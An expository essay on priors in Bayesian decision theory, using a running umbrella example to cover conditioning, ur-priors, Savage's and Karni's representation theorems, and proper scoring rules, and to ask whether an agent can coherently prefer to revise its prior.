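# Priors in Bayesian decision theory and whether an agent can coherently prefer to revise them

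## Priors, utilities and how a Bayesian agent decides

Bayesian decision theory is an account of how to choose without knowing what will happen. A Bayesian agent gives a probability to each way the world might be and a value to each way things might turn out, then picks the option whose possible results are best on average. When it learns something, it adjusts the probabilities by a fixed rule. The probabilities it starts from are its prior.

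Two agents with different priors can see the same evidence, reason correctly and still act differently. An agent might therefore wonder whether it would do better with a different prior. But it has to use probabilities to evaluate any replacement, and the only ones it has come from the prior it is questioning.

### Acts, states and outcomes

Decision theorists split a choice into acts, states and outcomes. An act is something the agent can do. A state is a way the world might be that lies outside the agent's control and bears on the result. An outcome is what the agent ends up with, given the act and the state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains these terms through a walker who must decide whether to take an umbrella. Here is a version of that choice with costs:

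| | it rains | it does not rain |
|---|---|---|
| carry the umbrella | cost 4 | cost 4 |
| leave it at home | cost 10 | cost 0 |

Utility is a number that measures how much the agent wants an outcome. In this example it is the cost with a minus sign, so a soaking has utility −10. A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, from 0 (certainty that it is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Credences have to obey the rules of probability: none is negative, a tautology gets 1, and the credence that either of two incompatible propositions is true equals the sum of the credences in each. An agent with credence 0.3 in rain therefore has credence 0.7 in no rain.

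The expected utility of an act A is the average of the utilities it might lead to, each weighted by the agent's credence in the state that would produce it:

EU(A) = Σ p(s) · U(A, s), summed over the states s.

At credence 0.3 in rain, leaving the umbrella has an expected loss of 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 0 = 3, and carrying it has a certain loss of 4, so the agent leaves it. At credence 0.5, leaving it would have an expected loss of 5, so the agent would carry it. The two acts tie at credence 0.4.

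The sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order. In the encyclopedia's version, the walker has credence 0.6 in rain, and the utilities are 0 for wet, 5 for dry but encumbered and 10 for dry and free. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 4. If the utilities are instead 2, 4 and 8, the ranking of outcomes is the same, but taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 4.4. The walker should take the umbrella when the credence in rain is above one half with the first utilities, and above two thirds with the second, and 0.6 lies between them. Doubling every utility, or adding 100 to each, would not change any choice.

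The formula uses the same credence in rain for both acts. That is harmless here, because carrying an umbrella neither causes rain nor is evidence of it. Theorists disagree about how to evaluate an act that is evidence about a state it cannot influence. Evidential decision theory weights outcomes by their probability given the act, while causal decision theory weights them by how likely the act would be to bring them about.

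The agent has three parts: a prior, a utility function and a rule for choosing. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* builds its model agent from the same parts. A change in any one of them can make the agent carry the umbrella. The agent will carry it if its prior credence in rain rises from 0.3 to 0.5. With the prior unchanged, it will also carry the umbrella if the disutility of carrying falls from 4 to 2. With both the prior and the utilities unchanged, it will carry the umbrella if it minimizes the worst possible loss instead of maximizing expected utility, because the worst loss is 4 if it carries the umbrella and 10 if it leaves it behind.

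The agent doesn't have to calculate expected utilities explicitly. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* stresses that the rule of maximizing expected utility specifies which acts a rational agent chooses, not the mental process behind them. Explicit calculation over a complete prior would be infeasible anyway. Fifty logically independent propositions have 2⁵⁰ combinations of true and false, more than a quadrillion, and without further assumptions a complete prior needs a number for almost every one. The probability of rain is a very small part of the prior whose revision is in question.

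### Conditioning

Suppose the agent can look at the morning sky before it sets out. Its prior then has to cover the sky as well as the rain:

| | dark sky | clear sky |
|---|---|---|
| rain | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| no rain | 0.16 | 0.54 |

The top row adds up to 0.3, as before. Suppose the agent then sees a dark sky. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes the correct response as zeroing followed by rescaling. The agent drops its credence in both clear-sky possibilities to zero, then divides the remaining 0.24 and 0.16 by their total, 0.40, so that they add up to 1 again. Its credence in rain is now 0.24/0.40 = 0.6. Leaving the umbrella has an expected loss of 6, so the agent takes it. A clear sky would have lowered its credence in rain to 0.06/0.60 = 0.1.

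This procedure is conditioning. In symbols, on learning E the agent moves its credence in any hypothesis H from p(H) to

p(H given E) = p(H and E) / p(E),

provided that p(E) is not zero. The figure of 0.6 was already implicit in the table before the agent went to the window. Looking at the sky settled which column to read, and the numbers in the column stayed in the same proportion. Conditioning applies a prior; it does not change it.

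Two priors can differ in ways that don't affect an agent's choices until evidence arrives. Suppose a second agent also assigns 0.3 to rain and 0.4 to a dark sky but treats the two as independent, so that its table reads 0.12 and 0.18 in the top row and 0.28 and 0.42 in the bottom. Before seeing the sky, both agents make the same choice about the umbrella. If the sky is dark, the first agent carries it and the second, whose credence in rain is still 0.3, does not. A proposed revision to a prior can therefore leave the agent's current credence in rain unchanged and alter only how that credence would respond to seeing the sky.

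An agent revises its prior when it replaces it with one that conditioning on the evidence received would not produce. For example, an agent has revised if it moves from 0.3 to 0.5 while lying in bed with no new evidence, or if it sees the dark sky and moves to 0.5 when conditioning with its own table would give 0.6. Conditioning cannot produce the first change because, as the philosopher Ye explains in *It Can Be Rational to Change Priors*, an agent that learns nothing new conditions on a tautology, which leaves its prior unchanged.

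### Three things called a prior

"Prior" has several uses, and much confusion about whether priors can change comes from sliding between them.

In the most common use, a prior is the credence an agent has just before it receives a particular piece of evidence. The agent at the window had a prior of 0.3 in rain, relative to the sky. Seeing the sky raised its credence to 0.6, so if it then taps a barometer, its prior relative to the barometer is 0.6. Ye holds that priors in this sense are fixed and cannot intelligibly change, because they are facts about the agent's credence at a past time. The agent may later decide that 0.3 was a foolish number, but it cannot change the fact that its credence at eight o'clock was 0.3.

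An ur-prior is something more durable: a standing probability function that encodes how the agent responds to any evidence it might get. If up is the ur-prior and E is *all* the evidence the agent has at a time, its credences at that time should be

cr(H) = up(H given E).

Philosophers have proposed versions of this rule since the 1950s without agreeing on what the function is. Meacham's *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization* lists the candidates, including the credences a subject should have with no evidence, the subject's actual initial credences, and the subject's standards for weighing evidence. If the ur-prior is the agent's initial credences, it makes no sense to speak of revising it, because it is a fact about the past. Ye has the evidential standards in mind. It makes sense to speak of revising these, because an agent has standards now (how strongly a dark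 sky supports rain, for example), will use them on the next thing it learns, and could have different ones tomorrow.

An agent's ur-prior, or standing prior, is distinct from its previous credence, as Meacham shows with a case in which a subject updates wrongly and then learns something else. In the umbrella example, suppose the agent sees the dark sky but miscalculates, setting its credence in rain at 0.2 instead of 0.6. It then notices that the barometer is falling, which on a dark morning is twice as likely if rain is coming as if it is not. If the agent conditions its latest credence on the barometer, the odds of rain go from 1:4 to 2:4, its credence becomes one third, and it leaves the umbrella at home. If it instead returns to its standing prior and conditions on sky and barometer together, the odds go from 3:2 to 6:2, its credence becomes 0.75, and it carries the umbrella. The second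 answer seems right because it corrects the earlier mistake. The correction shifts the agent's credence by more than the barometer alone could justify, but it does not revise the standing prior, which the agent had failed to apply.

Statisticians use "prior" for a probability distribution over an unknown quantity in a model, usually called a parameter. Let the parameter be the long-run share of rainy days in the agent's town, and suppose for simplicity that it is either 0.2 or 0.5. The agent's prior gives probability 2/3 to 0.2 and 1/3 to 0.5, so its credence in rain tomorrow is 2/3 × 0.2 + 1/3 × 0.5 = 0.3. If it rains tomorrow, conditioning raises the probability of 0.5 from 1/3 to 5/9, and the credence in rain the day after rises to about 0.37. The agent is unsure which share is right for its town, but it has a single prior and no cause to revise it, because it can deal with this uncertainty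 by conditioning on evidence.

A statistician may also replace a prior distribution without changing their beliefs. Some choose a distribution because it makes the calculation tractable, and many run an analysis under several distributions to see how much the answer depends on the choice. Replacing a distribution used in these ways is a modelling decision. But when the distribution represents what the statistician believes, it is part of their standing prior, and the question is again whether they can coherently prefer to revise it.

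### What "prefer another prior" means

Suppose an agent considers replacing its current prior p, which assigns rain a credence of 0.3, with a prior q, which assigns it 0.5, without any new evidence. The agent would leave its umbrella behind under p and carry it under q. Carrying the umbrella has an expected loss of 4 under either prior, while leaving it has an expected loss of 3 under p and 5 under q. Switching to q therefore raises the expected loss by 1 when evaluated with p and lowers it by 1 when evaluated with q. Both calculations are correct, so the claim that the agent prefers q to p is ambiguous until one specifies which prior is used to evaluate the switch.

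An agent deciding whether to replace its prior p evaluates the options using its current credences, which are those of p. If adopting another prior q would affect nothing except the agent's own choices, no q can have higher expected utility than p by those credences. This holds even if the agent sincerely wants whichever prior fits the weather better, because it has to use p to estimate how well each one fits.

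Comparing priors also requires a measure of value, which need not concern umbrellas and wet clothes. Much of the philosophical literature, including Ye's work, scores priors by accuracy, meaning how close their credences are to the truth. An agent could in principle favour q on one measure and p on the other. The exact question is whether an agent that holds p, and weighs consequences by p and its own values, can coherently rate coming to hold q above keeping p.

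An agent is reflectively consistent when, by its own standards, it does not prefer to replace its way of deciding. This applies to the whole agent, including its decision rule, and the best-known failure concerns that rule. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor puts $1 million in a closed box if she expects the agent to take only that box, and nothing if she expects the agent also to take an open box containing $1,000. Causal decision theory favours taking both boxes, because the contents are fixed by the time of the choice and taking both brings $1,000 more either way. But the day before, while its way of deciding can still affect the prediction, the same agent would prefer to be one that takes only the closed box. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) cite this case in *Understanding Trust*, a study of which properties of an artificial agent would survive its power to modify itself. They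 regard a decision theory that recommends switching to another as "in some sense inconsistent". The causal agent wants to replace its decision rule, but it may have no objection to its credences.

Demski and colleagues also make explicit that whether an agent prefers to modify its later self depends on which modifications are available, which the bare definition leaves implicit. An agent that would keep p when the only alternative is q might still give it up for a third prior, or for "whatever the weather service believes".

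Reflective consistency is a relation between an agent and its own standards, so an agent can have it and still be badly wrong. Suppose an agent has credence 0.05 in rain each day but lives where it rains on six days in ten. It loses 10 units of utility if it gets wet and 4 if it carries an umbrella. It leaves the umbrella at home every day because it expects to lose only 0.5 by doing so, but it actually loses 6 on average. It would decline a prior that matches the climate, because it calculates with its current credence that adopting the new prior would mean losing 4 a day to avoid an expected loss of 0.5. With most priors, conditioning on a few weeks of this weather would correct its credence. But a counterinductive prior, on which each rainy day makes the next one *less* likely, is also coherent, and an agent that holds one grows more confident after each rainy day that tomorrow will be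 dry. Ye mentions an argument from formal learning theory that such priors are irrational because an agent that holds one cannot converge to the truth in the long run.

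## Finding out which prior an agent acts on

To judge a proposal to replace an agent's prior, we first have to work out what that prior is. In the umbrella example, it was given as a table of numbers. With people, we can observe only their choices, and more than one prior can fit the same choices.

### Reading a prior off choices

In 1926 the philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed inferring a person's beliefs and desires from their choices. The statistician Leonard Savage built the best-known system for doing so in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). As Gaifman and Liu (2017) describe it in *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory*, Savage's system starts with a set of states, a set of consequences and the agent's preferences among acts, where an act is any rule that assigns a consequence to every state. Neither probabilities nor utilities appear at this stage.

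Savage's method starts with the agent's probabilities. If the agent would rather have a prize that depends on rain than the same prize depending on its train being late, it treats rain as more probable than a late train. To turn such comparisons into numbers, Savage needs events that divide more and more finely. For example, suppose a lottery has 1,000 tickets, each of which the agent considers equally likely to win. If the agent would rather bet on rain than on 299 of the tickets, but would rather bet on 301 of the tickets than on rain, its credence in rain lies between 0.299 and 0.301.

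Similar comparisons reveal the agent's utilities. We can set the utility of a soaking at 0 and that of a dry walk without an umbrella at 1. If the agent is indifferent between carrying the umbrella for certain and a gamble with a 0.6 chance of the dry walk and a 0.4 chance of the soaking, then carrying has utility 0.6. These are the utilities from the umbrella example (−10, 0 and −4) on a different scale.

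Savage's theorem covers any agent whose preferences meet seven conditions, roughly these:

- The agent can rank any two acts, and its rankings are transitive.
- Where two acts have the same consequences, those consequences make no difference to how it ranks them.
- It ranks consequences in the same order whichever event has occurred, leaving aside events it treats as impossible.
- Which of two events it would rather bet on does not depend on the prize.
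- It is not indifferent between everything.
- If it prefers one act to another, it can divide the states into finitely many events, each so improbable that changing what either act leads to in that event would not reverse the preference.
- If it prefers an act to every consequence that a second act might bring, it prefers the first act to the second.

For any such agent, there is a probability function and a utility function such that the agent always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. The utility function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit, and once it is fixed, the probability function is unique too.

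The theorem also requires a constant act for every consequence, meaning an act that brings about that consequence in every state. Gaifman and Liu object with Savage's own example, in which a cook making an omelette has five good eggs in the bowl and doesn't know whether the sixth egg is rotten. The cook would have to rank, alongside the real options, an act that produces a good six-egg omelette even if the sixth egg is rotten. Gaifman and Liu prove that two constant acts, one better than the other, are enough if the theory covers only acts with finitely many possible consequences.

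They also point out that the cook reasons in the opposite direction from the theorem, starting with how likely the egg is to be good and how tiresome it would be to wash an extra saucer, and forming a preference from those. Savage's construction is best understood as a way to measure a prior that the agent may have formed by other means. It also needs far more preferences than any ordinary decision supplies. The cook's problem has only two states, so the cook's preferences narrow down the probabilities and utilities but don't fix them.

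### The same choices from two different priors

Even a complete set of preferences determines the prior only if we adopt a convention. In *Bayesian Decision Theory and the Representation of Beliefs*, Karni (2007) identifies this convention as treating a given consequence as having the same utility in every state. The seven conditions don't imply this. They require the agent to rank consequences in the same order whether or not it rains, but the agent could still care more about all of them when it rains.

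Suppose an agent's prior gives 0.5 to rain and 0.5 to no rain. Act A has utility 10 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't, while act B has utility 4 either way. We could instead describe the agent with a prior that gives 0.8 to rain and 0.2 to no rain, multiplying every utility by 0.625 if it rains and by 2.5 if it doesn't.

| | prior (0.5, 0.5), original utilities | prior (0.8, 0.2), rescaled utilities |
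|---|---|---|
| act A | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 | 0.8 × 6.25 + 0.2 × 0 = 5 |
| act B | 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 4 = 4 | 0.8 × 2.5 + 0.2 × 10 = 4 |

The two descriptions also agree about every other act, because 0.8 × 0.625 and 0.2 × 2.5 both equal 0.5. More generally, we can multiply the probability of each state s by any positive number γ(s), divide the utilities in s by γ(s), and rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Each of the infinitely many choices of γ gives a description that fits the agent's preferences.

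Evidence does not separate the two descriptions, even though the agent conditions a different prior on each. Suppose the agent sees a dark sky, which is twice as likely if rain is coming as if it is not. Its credence in rain rises to 2/3 on the first description and to 8/9 on the second. Acts A and B now have expected utilities of 6.67 and 4 on the first, and of 5.56 and 3.33 on the second. Each figure on the second is five sixths of its counterpart on the first, so the ranking is the same. Karni proves that, in general, an onlooker who watches the agent's bets before and after the evidence cannot tell which prior it conditioned.

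The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* suggest that inference to the best explanation favours taking the expected-utility representation as a guide to the agent's real beliefs and desires. This supports crediting the agent with *some* prior and utility function instead of a more exotic psychology. It doesn't help us choose between (0.5, 0.5) and (0.8, 0.2), because both belong to expected-utility representations. Utilities that are constant across states are the simpler hypothesis, but an agent might well care more about money, or about company, on a wet day.

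A proposal to change an agent's prior is therefore definite only if it holds the agent's utilities fixed. Suppose someone advises the agent to move from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.8, 0.2). If the agent also multiplies its utilities by 0.625 in the rain and 2.5 in dry weather, it will choose exactly as before. If it keeps its utilities, some of its choices will change. For example, a bet worth 8 in dry weather and nothing in the rain had an expected utility of 4 under the old prior, so the agent preferred it to a certain 3. Under the new prior the bet has an expected utility of 1.6, so the agent turns it down. But the agent would have made the same switch if it had kept its old prior and started to care 1.6 times as much about outcomes in the rain and 0.4 times as much about outcomes in dry weather.

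### Karni's way of telling them apart

Karni thinks an agent's beliefs may be a real psychological quantity, and that richer choices could reveal it. In his framework, the agent jointly chooses an action, which influences how likely various effects are, and a bet on those effects. For example, a person might take up exercise, which lowers the risk of a heart attack, and buy health insurance, which pays out if one happens.

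His urn example shows how this helps. There are two sets of urns, K and K′. Each urn is either type 1, with equal numbers of red and black balls, or type 2, with twice as many red as black. The agent chooses which set its urn will come from and bets on the urn's type. Suppose its real credence that the urn is type 1 is 0.5 if it chooses K and 0.8 if it chooses K′. Suppose also that it doesn't care about the sets as such, so it is indifferent between them when its bet is worth 10 units of utility whatever the type.

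Suppose an onlooker misreads this agent, using the same factors as before. The onlooker attributes to the agent a higher credence in type 1, 0.8 for K and about 0.94 for K′, and multiplies the agent's utilities by 0.625 for type 1 and 2.5 for type 2. To keep the two sets comparable, the onlooker must also multiply the utilities of all outcomes of choosing K′ by 1.36. The misreading then gives both options a value of 10 and matches the agent's initial choices.

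The agent now learns that the first ball drawn from its urn will be black, whichever set it chooses. It is still indifferent, because its bet is worth 10 regardless of type. But when the onlooker conditions the wrong credences on a black ball, it values the option with K at 8.93 and the option with K′ at 9.52, so it wrongly predicts that the agent will choose K′. Karni's theorem shows more generally that if the agent's actions and observations are varied enough, only one set of probabilities predicts its choices both before and after the evidence.

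Karni uses a boat race to show how misreading an agent's probabilities can lead to a bad contract. An owner pays a skipper according to where the boat finishes, and wants the skipper to train the crew hard. The owner knows the skipper's present preferences but assumes the skipper shares the owner's probabilities, unaware that the skipper also cares about winning for its own sake. The first contract works as intended because the errors about belief and value cancel out. Then one of the three boats withdraws, and the owner updates the probabilities wrongly attributed to the skipper and offers a new contract based on them. The skipper may accept it and train the crew only lightly.

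Karni's test works only if the agent responds to evidence by conditioning and keeps its utilities fixed. If the agent revised its prior when it saw the evidence, an observer would mistake the revision for a sign of what the prior had been all along. The test can therefore identify an agent's prior if the agent never revises it, but cannot by itself establish that this condition holds.

### Small worlds and snap judgements

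All of this assumes that the agent's preferences are already consistent. Savage did not think that people start out that way, and he meant his theory for what he called small worlds. *Making decisions in large worlds* explains the idea with two proverbs Savage used. In a small world you can always look before you leap, while in a large world you cannot cross some bridges until you come to them. Binmore (2017) writes in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* that Savage considered it "preposterous" to apply his theory outside a small world.

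Leaving things out of a small world sometimes does no harm. Grant and Quiggin (2008), in *Bounded rationality and small worlds*, give two conditions that are jointly sufficient for the best choice in the small world to be part of the best choice in the large one. The first is that what the agent considers is probabilistically independent of what it ignores. The second is that its utility separates into a part for each, though a limited kind of interaction between the two is allowed. An agent that decides whether to take an umbrella without considering whether a neighbour will offer it a lift may violate both conditions, because the neighbour may be likelier to offer on wet mornings and a lift makes the umbrella less useful.

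Binmore also describes how, on his reading of Savage, a person he calls Alice gets a prior. She starts with gut feelings about what to believe now, and asks herself what her gut feelings would be after each possible course of events. These judgments will probably conflict, so she adjusts them, giving more weight to the ones she trusts more, until a single prior yields all of them by conditioning. Bayes' rule then serves as book-keeping, so she doesn't have to remember each judgment separately.

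Suppose Alice's snap judgements are that the chance of rain is 0.3, that the chance of a dark sky is 0.4, and that she would give rain 0.6 after a dark sky and 0.2 after a clear one. These are inconsistent, because the last three imply that the chance of rain is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.36. She could raise her present credence in rain to 0.36, lower her credence in rain after a clear sky to 0.1, or lower her credence in rain after a dark sky to 0.45. The second repair gives the first table in the umbrella example. If carrying an umbrella cost 5 instead of 4, she would need a credence in rain above 0.5 to take it, so on a dark morning she would leave it at home only if she had chosen the third repair.

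Consistency alone does not determine how Alice should repair her judgements. As *Rationality of Belief* observes, economists have defined rational belief by internal consistency alone, partly to avoid ruling out strange beliefs. Alice has to rely on her confidence in each judgement, and Binmore stresses that no formal theory describes this part of the process.

If Alice settles on 0.36, she is better described as arriving at a prior than as revising one, even though her credence in rain has changed without any evidence. A revision replaces one prior with another, and Alice had no prior to replace, because no single probability function yielded all four of her judgements. When the economist Maurice Allais caught Savage giving inconsistent answers to a set of choices between gambles, Savage similarly changed his answers until they were consistent. Alice would be revising a prior if, a week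 after finishing this process and having learned nothing, she traded her consistent judgements for a different consistent set.

Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, goes further, arguing that people construct their probabilities and preferences while analysing a problem. He regards an expected-utility analysis as an argument by analogy that compares the decision to a gambler's in a pure game of chance, and the comparison may or may not be convincing. If he is right, the question of which prior a person held before any analysis may have no answer. Binmore similarly says that Alice may be unable to finish adjusting her judgements, in which case she may not end up with even a definite *set* of candidate priors.

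### The real prior of an imperfect agent

A harder case is an agent that has arrived at a prior but fails to use it. Suppose an agent has studied years of weather records and accepts that rain follows a dark sky six times in ten. On dark mornings, though, it is half asleep and feels that the chance is about 0.35. Carrying the umbrella is again a loss of 4, so it leaves the umbrella at home. Thinking about this in the evening, it judges that 0.6 is the better number. Does this agent prefer a prior other than its own?

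One answer is no, because 0.6 already belongs to the agent's real prior. The agent recognises that prior as better, tries to act on it and uses it to judge how well its morning habits are working. The 0.35 comes from a crude tool that the agent uses because it has nothing better, and it may replace that tool at any time. On this view, it makes sense to call the tool more or less accurate, but not the prior. The agent can find out what its real prior implies and get better at following it, but it cannot step outside that prior and judge it to be deficient.

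The rival answer is that an agent's prior is whatever describes how its beliefs actually respond to evidence. This agent responds to a dark sky with a probability of 0.35, so its prior contains 0.35, and 0.6 is an ideal it fails to meet. Such an agent can judge its own prior inferior, much as someone with poor eyesight can know that other people see better. People who know that they fall short of an ideal Bayesian seem to be in this position.

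On the first reading, an agent cannot prefer to revise its prior, almost by definition. Whatever the agent endorses on reflection counts as the prior it had all along, so any change it welcomes counts as a correction of its tools. This fits some cases well, such as the agent that miscalculated after seeing a dark sky and then went back to its standing prior. But if *every* welcome change counts as a correction, no possible behavior could contradict the claim that no agent prefers another prior.

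On the second reading, the preference is real, but we have to explain what the agent's unfavourable judgement of its prior is based on. Suppose the agent could arrange in the evening for someone to put the umbrella in its bag on every dark morning. At 0.6, leaving the umbrella behind on such a morning has an expected loss of 6 and carrying it has a loss of 4, so the arrangement reduces the expected loss by 2. At 0.35, leaving it behind has an expected loss of only 3.5, so the arrangement increases the expected loss by 0.5. If the agent makes the arrangement, it is evaluating its morning prior with a different one. With its utilities held fixed, no single prior accounts for both what it does in the morning and what it arranges in the evening.

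An ideal Bayesian agent acts on the prior it endorses. If an agent acts on a different prior from the one it endorses, it can coherently want to replace the prior it acts on, provided that it judges the replacement by the prior it endorses. Whether it could also coherently want to replace the prior it endorses is a separate question, which bringing its habits into line with that prior would not settle.

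## Comparing two priors by the one the agent holds now

Take an agent that acts on the prior it endorses, and call that prior p. Someone proposes that it adopt q instead. If its utilities stay as they are, the agent can evaluate the proposal in two steps. It works out which act it would choose if it held q, then calculates the expected utility of that act with p. Write A(q) for the act with the highest expected utility according to q, and EUₚ for an expected utility calculated with p. Then

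value of adopting q, judged by p = EUₚ(A(q)).

By this standard no proposed prior can beat p, and the proof takes two lines:

1. A(p) has the highest EUₚ of all the acts available to the agent, because that is how an agent with prior p chooses.
2. A(q) is one of those acts, so EUₚ(A(q)) ≤ EUₚ(A(p)).

In the umbrella example, carrying costs 4, a soaking costs 10, and the agent carries the umbrella if its credence in rain is above 0.4. These are the expected losses from acting on three different credences:

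| | act on 0.3 | act on 0.35 | act on 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| judged by credence 0.3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| judged by credence 0.6 | 6 | 6 | 4 |

An agent with credence 0.3 would raise its expected loss from 3 to 4 by adopting 0.6. An agent with credence 0.6 would raise its expected loss from 4 to 6 by adopting 0.3. Moving from 0.3 to 0.35 would not change the agent's expected loss, because it would leave the umbrella at home either way. The proof allows for such ties, since it shows only that q cannot be better than p.

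The same calculation applies to how a prior responds to evidence. The two agents discussed earlier both gave 0.3 to rain and 0.4 to a dark sky, but only the first treated a dark sky as a sign of rain. If the first agent can see the sky before it sets out, it will carry the umbrella only when the sky is dark, with an expected loss of 0.4 × 4 + 0.06 × 10 = 2.2. If it swapped to the second agent's prior, it would always leave the umbrella at home. Judged by its current prior, that plan has an expected loss of 3, which is 0.8 higher. The second agent would also expect to do worse by swapping, because by its prior the first agent's plan has an expected loss of 0.4 × 4 + 0.18 × 10 = 3.4, compared with 3 for its own.

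### What the proof assumes

The agent has to know exactly what q is to work out which act A(q) is. Carr (2019), in *A modesty proposal*, discusses options that don't meet this condition. She calls them credal gambles, and they give the agent different credences depending on how the world turns out to be. One would give it credence 1 in rain if rain is coming and credence 0 if not. An agent that could take this gamble would carry its umbrella on rainy days only, so at credence 0.3 it would expect to lose 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 instead of 3. The gamble therefore looks better to the agent than keeping credence 0.3, even though neither 1 nor 0 does as a fixed credence. Nobody can simply decide to believe whatever is true, but deferring to a source whose credences one doesn't yet know can be a weaker version of the same gamble.

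The proposal must also carry no information. If a forecaster recommends 0.6, her recommendation may be evidence of rain, and the agent should condition on it before comparing the two priors.

Finally, q must matter only through the acts it leads to. In *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, Levinstein (2017) spells this out by assuming that the agent's credences don't affect which state obtains and that the agent doesn't value particular credences for their own sake. The first assumption fails if, for example, confidence improves a performance, and the second fails if the agent values the comfort of being confident that their colleagues like them.

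Demski and colleagues need a similar condition for an agent that can modify itself. Their agent chooses a policy, which is a complete rule for what to do in every situation, and picks the one with the highest expected utility under its prior. In their model, any policy that involves self-modification has the same outward behaviour as some policy that doesn't. If utility depends only on outward behaviour, the two are equally good, and the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The argument would fail in an environment that rewarded agents for how they think rather than for what they do.

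### Choices the agent cannot foresee

The tie between 0.3 and 0.35 arises because the agent faces only one choice. Suppose instead that it will lose 1 if it rains and that someone will offer it full insurance at a price t that it doesn't yet know. It considers all prices from 0 to 1 equally likely.

An agent that acts on credence x buys the insurance if t is below x. If it buys, it pays t. If it doesn't, it bears the risk, which has an expected cost of p according to its actual credence p. Judged by p, the expected cost of acting on x is therefore

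C(x) = ∫₀ˣ t dt + ∫ₓ¹ p dt = x²/2 + p(1 − x).

Acting on p itself has an expected cost of C(p) = p − p²/2. The difference is

C(x) − C(p) = x²/2 − px + p²/2 = (x − p)²/2.

The formula also has a geometric explanation. Acting on x and acting on p lead to different decisions only at prices t between the two, where the wrong decision costs |t − p|. This cost grows linearly from zero at t = p to |x − p| at t = x, so the total over these prices is the area of a triangle whose base and height are both |x − p|.

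For an agent with credence 0.3, acting on 0.6 adds 0.045 to an expected cost of 0.255, and acting on 0.35 adds 0.00125. There is no longer a tie, because some possible prices lie between any two credences. But small departures from p add little to the expected cost, because an error one tenth the size adds one hundredth as much.

### How practical losses become scoring rules

A scoring rule gives a credence a penalty that depends on whether the proposition is true. We can get one from the insurance example by calculating the agent's losses once the weather is known. If it rained, the agent should have bought insurance at any price, and acting on a credence of x lost it an average of (1 − x)²/2 more than necessary. If it stayed dry, the agent should never have bought insurance, and it lost an average of x²/2. These losses are half the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the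 credence and the truth value (1 for true, 0 for false).

The Brier score is strictly proper, so an agent with any credence p minimizes its expected penalty only by acting on p. *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (Schervish 1989) showed that a single framework covers all proper scoring rules and simple choices between two acts. Levinstein uses this result to explain why a practical agent should score its credences with a proper rule.

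Any choice between an act that is better in rain and one that is better in dry weather has stakes and a cutoff t, the credence in rain above which the agent should choose the first act. Levinstein calculates the stakes by subtracting the loss that the agent can't avoid in each state, then adding the losses that remain. In the umbrella example, these are 6 for being caught in the rain without the umbrella and 4 for carrying it on a dry day, so the stakes are 10. Dividing each loss by the stakes gives 0.6 and 0.4, which are 1 − t and t for a cutoff of 0.4.

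An agent that doesn't know which choices it will face can give each cutoff a weight m(t): the probability density of facing a choice with that cutoff, multiplied by the stakes it expects if it does. If the agent acts on x and it rains, it goes wrong whenever the cutoff is above x. If it stays dry, the agent goes wrong whenever the cutoff is below x. Its expected avoidable losses are

g₁(x) = ∫ₓ¹ (1 − t) m(t) dt in rain, and

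g₀(x) = ∫₀ˣ t m(t) dt in dry weather.

By Schervish's theorem, these two functions always form a proper scoring rule, and a strictly proper one if m is positive almost everywhere. We can check this from the expected penalty under p, which is p·g₁(x) + (1 − p)·g₀(x). Its slope at x is (x − p)·m(x), so the penalty falls as x rises towards p and increases beyond it. If m is zero over some range around p, all credences in that range have the same expected penalty. This is why 0.3 and 0.35 tied when all the weight lay on the umbrella's cutoff of 0.4. Conversely, with minor exceptions, every proper scoring rule comes from some m.

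An agent that considers all cutoffs equally important gets the Brier score, up to a constant. If it sets m(t) = 1/(t(1 − t)), which puts far more weight on cutoffs near 0 and 1, it gets the logarithmic score, which penalizes a credence x by −ln x if the proposition is true and −ln(1 − x) if it is false. Levinstein illustrates the difference with a house fire. How much insurance is worth buying depends heavily on whether the owner's credence in a fire next year is 0.01 or 0.0001, yet the Brier score gives the gap between them no more weight than a gap of the same width around 0.5. The logarithmic score gives it far more weight, but it doesn't fit perfectly either, because hardly any real decision depends on whether the credence is one in a million or one in ten million.

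Under every strictly proper scoring rule, an agent with prior p expects to do best by keeping it, but different rules can rank the alternatives differently. Suppose an agent with credence 0.1 has to act on either 0.01 or 0.2. Under the quadratic rule, acting on x instead of p adds (x − p)²/2 to its expected loss. That is 0.00405 for 0.01 and 0.005 for 0.2, so the agent prefers 0.01. Under the logarithmic rule, the added losses are 0.144 and 0.037, so it prefers 0.2. An agent that couldn't keep its prior would therefore need to know what it would use the new one for before choosing a replacement.

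### Accuracy for its own sake

Some natural measures of accuracy are not proper. If the penalty is the absolute difference between credence and truth value, an agent with credence 0.3 in rain expects a penalty of 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42 for its own credence, but only 0.3 for a credence of 0. By this measure, the agent would prefer to be certain that it won't rain. The two-line proof doesn't rule this out, because the proof is about choices, not distances from the truth.

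If accuracy is all that matters, it is hard to say what is wrong with plain distance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) sets out an argument by James Joyce. Joyce holds that for any probability function, there is some evidence to which it is the only rational response. But if a measure isn't strictly proper, someone with a particular probability function would rate an alternative at least as highly and could rationally move to it, so the original function wouldn't be the only rational response. Alan Hájek has criticized this argument and Richard Pettigrew has defended it. It can't settle whether an agent may coherently prefer another prior, because it requires that acceptable measures never favour a move.

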